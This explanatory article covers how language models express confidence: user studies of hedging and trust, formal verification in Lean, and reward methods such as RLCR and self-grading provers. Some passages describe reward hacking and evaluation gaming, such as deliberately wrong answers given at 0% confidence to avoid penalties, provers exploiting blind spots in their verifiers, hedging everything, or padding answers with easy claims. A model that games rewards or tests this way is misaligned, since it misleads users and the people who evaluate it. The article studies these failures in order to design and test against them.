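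When Marvin sounded confident only about right answers and hedged only wrong ones, people learned the pattern within about 20 rounds and made the better choice 97% of the time overall. In two other versions, Marvin's wording was misleading five times in the first 20 rounds and reliable in the last 30.

| Marvin's early mistakes | Good choices, first 20 rounds | Good choices, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|---|
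| Five wrong answers stated confidently | 76% | 86% |
| Five right answers with a hedge | 66% | 98% |

Hedging right answers hurt people more at first than confident mistakes did, but people recovered almost completely from the needless hedges. In the last 30 rounds, they made fewer than one bad choice, compared with about four after the confident mistakes. People who had seen the confident mistakes also followed 9% of hedged answers, compared with 3% for a separate control group, although every hedged answer in that version was wrong. The confident mistakes made all of Marvin's wording harder to interpret. The study tested a small group in one sitting, so it can't show whether the damage lasts for weeks.

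Warren and colleagues also measured trust before and after telling people whether the answer was right. On the five-point scale, trust rose by 0.45 points after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell further when the chatbot had been confidently wrong, though confidence had a much smaller effect than being wrong. People who had seen high confidence may also have had more trust to lose. Once people knew whether the answer was right, whether they had seen a label, a percentage or sources no longer affected their trust.

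### Do readers punish honest hedging?

A developer might argue that a model that hedges honestly will lose users to one that doesn't, and there is some evidence that users prefer confident answers. First-person hedges lowered people's wish to use the search engine from 3.25 to 2.91, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Zhou and colleagues found that, in the paired comparisons developers use to train models, people chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones.

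But people in these comparisons also chose plain answers 9% more often than emphatic ones with phrases such as "I'm sure". Their dislike of hedges may be partly justified. Models hedge more often when they are wrong, so the hedged answers may have been worse.

Other results count against the developer's argument. In the search-engine experiment, neither kind of hedge changed how trustworthy people thought the system was, and impersonal hedges didn't make them want to use it less. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot wasn't confident about health advice, though only 42% said so for role-play and games. People in these studies couldn't switch to a rival chatbot, so the results can't show how many customers a developer would lose by hedging honestly.

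The wording that people like best may not help them most. Of the three groups that saw the search engine's answers, the group least keen to use it again gave the most correct answers. A developer who chose the wording by how keen people were to use the search engine again would have picked the impersonal hedges, which had no proven benefit.

Ratings of trust have the same weakness. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which people trusted answers equally whether the explanation was genuine or misrepresented how the model had reached its answer. Developers should therefore measure and report separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

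### What "checked in Lean" means to a reader

Most readers can't inspect the evidence behind the label "checked in Lean". In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) think that people who know about formal systems tend to trust a "formally certified" proof beyond all doubt. They worry that a wrong proof with that label would be extremely hard to catch. This is their opinion, not an experimental result, but it is consistent with how the interviewee took "confident" to mean "double-checked".

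One paper shows how easily the label "formally verified" can be applied too broadly. Its abstract describes a system whose final proofs are formally verified in Lean and which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A notice above the abstract warns that the checking is unfinished and that readers should not yet take any of the proofs as correct. A model that summarised only the abstract would report the proofs as verified and omit the warning.

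Some mathematicians remain unsatisfied even after a result has been checked. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that "this is also basically an appeal to authority". He says he doesn't know that a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

Friedman borrows the mathematician David Bessis's example that a straight line can cross a circle at most twice. Anyone who doubts this can try to picture a line that crosses three times, and failing makes the claim convincing. Friedman accepts that Lean automates the sceptic's work of challenging each step, but argues that a certificate can't replace this kind of personal conviction.

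One reply is that readers don't have to take the author's word, because anyone can rerun the check, as dozens of people did with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) add that the program that found the proof can be unreliable, as long as the kernel accepts the result. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends that a person check the short, readable part of an argument and a formal system check the long, mechanical part.

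This reply only partly succeeds. A reader who reruns the check no longer has to trust the author, but still has to trust the kernel and whoever confirmed that the formal statement means what it should. Someone who can't read Lean has to take that on authority, but the authority is unusually easy to challenge. For example, an outsider exposed the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture within three days.

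Rerunning the check shows that a theorem is true but not why, so it doesn't answer Friedman's point about understanding. A model can still call the theorem proved, since that claim doesn't depend on the reader understanding the proof. For readers who can't inspect the code, the model should state the theorem in plain words, say who confirmed the formal statement and which programs accepted the proof, and link to instructions for repeating the check.

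### Choosing words for particular readers

People rely on plain answers about as often as on answers marked "I'm certain", so a model should reserve plain wording for claims it can support. For other claims, the evidence for using "I'm not sure, but" is better than the evidence for "It's not clear, but". Microsoft includes first-person hedges in its design guidance as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their actual users.

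An answer given with low confidence should be short, because extra explanation makes people more confident without helping them spot errors. The model can use the space saved to give the passage or calculation that would settle the question. If the model's confidence is barely higher for right answers than for wrong ones, hedges based on it won't help, and the designer should improve the confidence estimate before working on the wording.

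Most of this evidence comes from adults in the United States who read a few answers in English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) finds that people also rely too much on overconfident models in other languages. Readers elsewhere may still interpret particular hedges differently, so a designer can't assume that a translated "I'm not sure, but" will have the same effect.

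The evidence on experts is also thin. Steyvers and colleagues found that people who rated themselves more knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers, but self-rated knowledge is a poor proxy for professional training. Villavicencio and colleagues excluded anyone with a medical job. A doctor can often recognise a wrong dose even when the model doesn't hedge, but Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research showing that clinicians often struggle to interpret risk estimates. A hospital should therefore test any confidence display on its own staff.

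Several of the experiments also used older models, or sets of answers about half of which were wrong. Newer models make fewer errors on everyday questions, so their readers may take a rare hedge more seriously, or may have stopped checking answers by the time one appears.

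## Training and testing a model to express the right certainty

Developers can improve a model's confidence estimates by changing how they train it. Ordinary training tends to make models overconfident, partly because of how developers grade answers and which answers human raters prefer.

### Why ordinary training produces overconfidence

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, a program compares each answer with the answer key, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then gets 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" gets 0. "The answer is 12" and "The answer is probably 12" get the same reward, so this reward does not encourage the model to hedge when it is unsure.

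In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They then asked the model for its confidence. It was right 63% of the time. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.37, the same as its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same ECE and AUROC. On six other sets of questions, the ECE and the error rate were both 0.46.

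The training improved calibration on HotpotQA, where the ECE fell from 0.53 because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. On the other six sets, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

Many chat questions have no answer key, so developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the reward. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a random confidence score from 0 to 10 to the end of each answer. When they gave one reward model two copies of the same good answer, it scored the copy with high confidence above the copy with low confidence 2,884 times and below it 89 times. It picked the better of two different answers 92% of the time without confidence scores, but 41% of the time when the worse answer had the high confidence score. A second reward model had a weaker form of the same bias.

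This is only indirect evidence about human raters. Leng and colleagues point out that the training data for reward models rarely includes confidence scores, so the bias may not come from the raters' choices. The direct evidence comes from an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which people preferred plain answers to both hedged and emphatic ones. Raters therefore probably teach models to drop hedges more than to add "I'm certain", but readers still take plain answers as certain.

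Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to favour high confidence on the better answer and low confidence on the worse one. On a set of school mathematics problems, this lowered a Llama model's ECE by 6.4 percentage points compared with ordinary training. The benefit may not carry over to other subjects. *From Sampling to Cognition*, by Li, He and colleagues, reports an ECE of 26.8% with the method on general-knowledge questions, compared with 26.5% for a Llama model without it.

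### Rewarding honest confidence

When there is an answer key, a developer can reward the stated confidence directly. In the method of Damani and colleagues, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

The second term is the Brier penalty. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

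$$p-\bigl[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\bigr]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The model's average reward is highest when its stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, its probability of being right. That reward is $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. At $p=0.6$, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average and stating 100% earns 0.20.

A model trained on the Brier penalty alone could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an answer honestly rated at 60% would lose 0.24 on average. RLCR prevents this by also giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer, so the honest answer earns 0.36 on average and the deliberately wrong one earns 0. With a logarithmic penalty instead, the honest answer would gain 0.60 on average for correctness but lose 0.67, so the deliberately wrong answer would still score higher.

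The table compares RLCR with the ordinary reward.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | Ordinary | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | Ordinary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
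| Mathematics | Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | Ordinary | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | RLCR | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR lost little accuracy, and it improved calibration on new subjects too. But an ECE of 0.21 or 0.25 is still too high to take the stated percentage literally.

The model's written comments on its uncertainty improved less than its stated confidence levels. In mathematics, the comments were generic and often didn't refer to any particular step, so a model can state a well-calibrated 70% without telling the reader what to check. To improve the comments, Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 written by DeepSeek-R1. Its ECE on other subjects then fell to 0.18, but its accuracy on them also fell, to 43.8%.

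The formula also doesn't guarantee that training will reach the best policy. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, report that training forecasters on verifiable outcomes worsens their calibration, although the Brier score should in principle improve it.

### Training for every threshold at once

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first tried the threshold rule. They put a random threshold $t$ in each prompt and subtracted $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. This failed because $t$ had little effect on the model, Qwen3-4B, which declined too many questions even when there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

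They then had the model state its confidence $p$, and calculated what it would earn if it answered only when $p$ was at least $t$. To keep the penalties finite, they rescaled the points to 1 for a right answer, $2t-1$ for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The average over all thresholds is

$$\int_0^p(2c-1)\,dt+\int_p^1(2t-1)\,dt=2pc-p^2=c-(p-c)^2$$

This is the RLCR reward, so training a model to do well at every threshold is the same as training it to state its confidence honestly. The designer can choose a threshold for each use after training.

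On 100 very hard competition problems, training with this reward gave an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.79 for ordinary reinforcement learning, and slightly higher accuracy. The model's ability to judge its own answers transferred only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, close to that of the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the model was right only 6% of the time, so an error of 0.46 means its stated confidence still averaged about 50%.

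Wu and colleagues also trained the model to rate each step of a solution, although they knew only whether the final answer was right. Multiplying the ratings works poorly, because a model can give all ten steps of a wrong solution 80% and still get a suitably low total of 11% without identifying the error. Taking the lowest rating as the total encourages the model to find the weakest step, which it must do to hedge in the right place. The AUROC for individual claims was 0.79 with the lowest rating, 0.74 with multiplication and 0.62 before training.

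### Rewarding a gap in confidence

In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) varied the weight of a Brier penalty. They found that accuracy traded off against calibration and that no weight consistently improved both.

Their alternative stops the model at several points in its reasoning and has it answer several times from each. A point is good if at least half of those answers are right. A probe estimates the model's confidence $C$ at each point, and the reward is

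$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\bigl(\overline{C}_{\text{good}}-\overline{C}_{\text{bad}}\bigr)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 or −1, the bars are averages over the good and bad points, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the gap. The model gains by being more confident at good points than at bad ones, whatever the exact numbers.

Across five mathematics tests, this gave an ECE of 0.091, compared with 0.130 for ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.189 for RLCR. Accuracy was between 61% and 62% for all three. The comparison is not quite fair to RLCR, because its confidence was the number the model stated, while the other two methods used probes. RLCR also had the lower ECE on the easiest test, at 0.065 against 0.133. But on GPQA, the graduate science questions, RLCR was right only 17% of the time, compared with 36% for ordinary reinforcement learning, a much larger loss of accuracy than Damani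 and colleagues found.

RLCR's stated confidence also clustered at a few values, which makes it hard to set a precise threshold. A probe gives finer distinctions, but readers see its output only if the designer converts it into words or a number. Wang and colleagues did not test that conversion.

### Matching hedges to repeated answers

Eikema and colleagues trained models to hedge without using an answer key. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 questions and measured how often the other samples agreed with each answer. A second model then rewrote the answers to include the hedge that matched this level of agreement on their scale of probability words, and they trained the first model on the rewritten answers.

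Their score for how well wording matched agreement rose from about 0.52 to between 0.71 and 0.79. It was almost as high on two question sets that the researchers had not used in training. Accuracy fell by up to 3.6 percentage points.

The main weakness is that if a model repeats the same misconception ten times, it learns to call that misconception "certain". One trained model also described 54% of its answers as "impossible" or "almost impossible", which is of little use to a reader. The tests covered only short answers, nearly all of which made a single claim.

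Li and colleagues use an answer key to set the training target. The target is mostly the share of ten sampled answers that are right, adjusted for how scattered the wrong answers are and how often the model declines to answer. Across six sets of questions, the average ECE fell from 25.4% to 6.4% and the AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.67. But if all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the target is 25% confidence, while scattered wrong answers get a target near zero. This difference reflects how consistently the model gives the same answer, but a reader would want low confidence in both cases.

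### Provers that grade their own proofs

Checking a model's final answer against a key doesn't show whether its proof is right. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a verifier on proofs that experts had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could give the right score but cite faults that didn't exist, so they trained a second checker to judge whether the faults were real. By that checker's own ratings, the quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

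They then trained a prover to write a proof and grade it. Before this training, it tended to claim success even when the verifier could easily find a flaw. If $s$ is the verifier's score for the proof, $s'$ the prover's own score and $m$ the quality of its written assessment, the reward is

$$R=0.76\,s+0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

The table assumes that a correct verdict comes with a good assessment, so that $m=1$.

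| Proof | The prover's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1.00 |
| Right | Wrong | 0.76 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.24 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 |

Admitting a failure therefore earns more than hiding it. But the reward doesn't teach much caution, because the prover maximizes it by claiming success whenever a proof's probability $p$ of being right is above 50%. Calling the proof right earns $p$ on average, and calling it wrong earns $0.76p+0.24(1-p)$. A reader who needs 90% confidence would have to ask for more checks, or the developer could have the prover state a probability and apply a Brier penalty.

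The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition, using many attempts and up to 64 checks of each proof. Experts graded the proofs. On problems it didn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its work. The sample is small, and in the last two rounds of training the verifier learned from automatic labels instead of human ones. If the verifier consistently misses a kind of error, the prover can learn to make that error without losing any reward.

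Later work has tried to make verifiers stricter or base them on firmer evidence. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier whose training also rewards accurate explanations of faults. The system accepts a proof only if the verifier accepts it in all eight passes, and it outperformed GPT-5.5. But all eight passes use the same model, so they can still miss the same error. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead uses Lean to help train verifiers of ordinary written proofs.

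Developers can also reward a prover when Lean accepts its formal proof. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that such outside checks make it harder for a model to confirm its own mistakes, but that the formal statement may still differ from the claim it was meant to express.

Rewarding good reasoning can also encourage checking. In *PAPO* (2026), a model trained this way explicitly checked its answer in 47.7% of the olympiad problems it solved, compared with 22.7% for a model rewarded only for final answers. The comparison covers only problems that both models solved, so it doesn't show whether the extra checks caught any errors.

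### Correcting the wording afterwards

A designer who can't retrain a model can edit its answers. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* has four steps:

1. Estimate the model's confidence, for example from the agreement among 20 sampled answers.
2. Correct the estimate using past questions with known answers.
3. Look up hedges that convey the corrected confidence in a prepared list.
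4. Have another model rewrite the answer with one of those hedges.

The correction lowered the ECE of the wording by 45% to 59% on three sets of questions when it used agreement among samples as the estimate. When the researchers made the correction with one set and tested it on another, the ECE still fell by 30% to 62%.

Nobody has shown that these rewritten answers help people make better decisions. Three small language models, used in place of human readers, rated both the hedges for the list and the finished answers, so the method may partly be fitting how those models interpret hedges. The researchers did compare the models' ratings with human ones on a separate test. Like any recalibration, the second step also leaves the model's ranking ability unchanged.

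### A test protocol

The studies above mostly test questions that have one short, correct answer. Researchers need a wider range of claims to test whether a model states the right things as certain.

1. **Choose the questions.** Include formally checkable, empirically settled and heuristically likely claims, with easy and hard examples of each. Add false versions of true claims. For heuristically likely claims, use questions whose answers the evaluator knows but the model can't, such as recent unpublished results.
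2. **Collect ordinary answers.** Use the prompt and tools that real users will have, and don't mention confidence.
3. **Extract each claim and its expressed certainty.** The person or model doing this should not know which claims are true. Check a sample by hand. Eikema and colleagues compared GPT-5's ratings with 100 hand labels and found a rank correlation of 0.92, which confirms the order of the ratings but not their level.
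4. **Grade the truth separately.** Remove the hedges first, so that a confident tone can't influence the grader. Use a computation or a checked proof where possible, and otherwise two experts with sources.
5. **Grade the support.** Count a flat assertion of a merely likely claim as unsupported, even if the claim turns out to be true.
6. **Report the results for each kind of claim.** Give the accuracy among flat assertions, the coverage (the share of claims the model states flatly), the calibration and the ranking ability. Give the share of questions it declined as well.

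### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose an evaluator tests two models on 200 claims, of which 80 are formally checkable, 70 empirically settled and 50 heuristically likely. Each model answers all 200 and gets 150 (75%) right. The evaluator counts a flat assertion as 100% confidence and a hedge as 50%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Flat assertions | 180 | 110 |
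| False flat assertions | 42 | 3 |
| Accuracy among flat assertions | 76.7% | 97.3% |
| Coverage | 90% | 55% |
| Right answers among hedged claims | 12 of 20 | 43 of 90 |
| ECE | 0.22 | 0.025 |
| Brier score | 0.235 | 0.128 |
| AUROC | 0.54 | 0.83 |

An ordinary leaderboard would rank the models equally, but Model A states 14 times as many false claims with certainty as Model B does. If a true claim stated with certainty earns 1 point, a false one loses 9 and a hedged answer earns nothing, Model A scores $138-42\times9=-240$ and Model B scores $107-3\times9=80$.

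The results for each kind of claim show where the problem lies.

| Kind of claim | Model A: flat assertions (false) | Model B: flat assertions (false) |
|---|---|---|
| Formally checkable | 76 (12) | 60 (2) |
| Empirically settled | 65 (11) | 50 (1) |
| Heuristically likely | 39 (19) | 0 (0) |

Model A stated 39 claims as certain when heuristic arguments only made them likely. Twenty turned out to be true, but all 39 were unsupported when the model made them. Its developer should look first at how the model handles conjectures and forecasts.

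Model B hedged 43 right answers, so a reader may take time to check them unnecessarily. The test is also too small to show that Model B is safe for high-stakes questions. With three errors in 110 flat assertions, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 0.6% to 8%, so the evaluator can't conclude that the model's flat assertions are 99% reliable.

### How a test can mislead

A model that hedges everything makes no false flat assertions. If it says "probably" for all 200 answers, the evaluator reads that as 75%, and 150 answers are correct, its ECE is zero. The evaluator also needs its coverage, which is zero, and its AUROC, which is 0.50, to see that the hedges don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

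Another model might state only the 40 easiest claims flatly, get them all right and decline the other 160. Its flat assertions would be 100% accurate but cover only 20% of the claims. Evaluators should therefore give models the same questions and compare their accuracy at similar coverage. A model can also pad a long answer with easy truths such as "Paris is in France", so evaluators should count only claims that help answer the question.

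A constant "90%" gives an ECE of 0.15 on this test, which looks better than Model A's 0.22, and it would look better still on a somewhat easier test. Wu and colleagues found a real case in which high accuracy made a model look better calibrated than it was. When they rated individual claims in solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a calibration error of 0.13, about half that of their best trained model, but 89% of its claims were right. Its AUROC was lower, at 0.72 against 0.79. Testing a model on both easy and hard questions makes this effect easier to notice.

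Mistakes in the answer key matter most for the best models. If 2% of the key is wrong, a model that makes 110 true flat assertions will appear to make about two false ones. Most of Model B's three errors could be mistakes in the key. An evaluator should recheck every apparent error, along with a sample of the answers marked right, because a faulty key can also hide errors. Keys can also go out of date. One written in October 2026 would list "The Riemann hypothesis is true" as unsupported, which would become wrong if the hypothesis were later proved.

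A faulty answer key does more damage in training. If it marks 2% of a model's right answers wrong at random, the Brier reward is highest when the model states 98% confidence in claims that are certainly true. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors could make training on mathematics unstable, so they kept only problems with numerical answers, which a program can grade almost perfectly. This makes the reward more reliable, but the model isn't trained to judge proofs or claims that need a written explanation.
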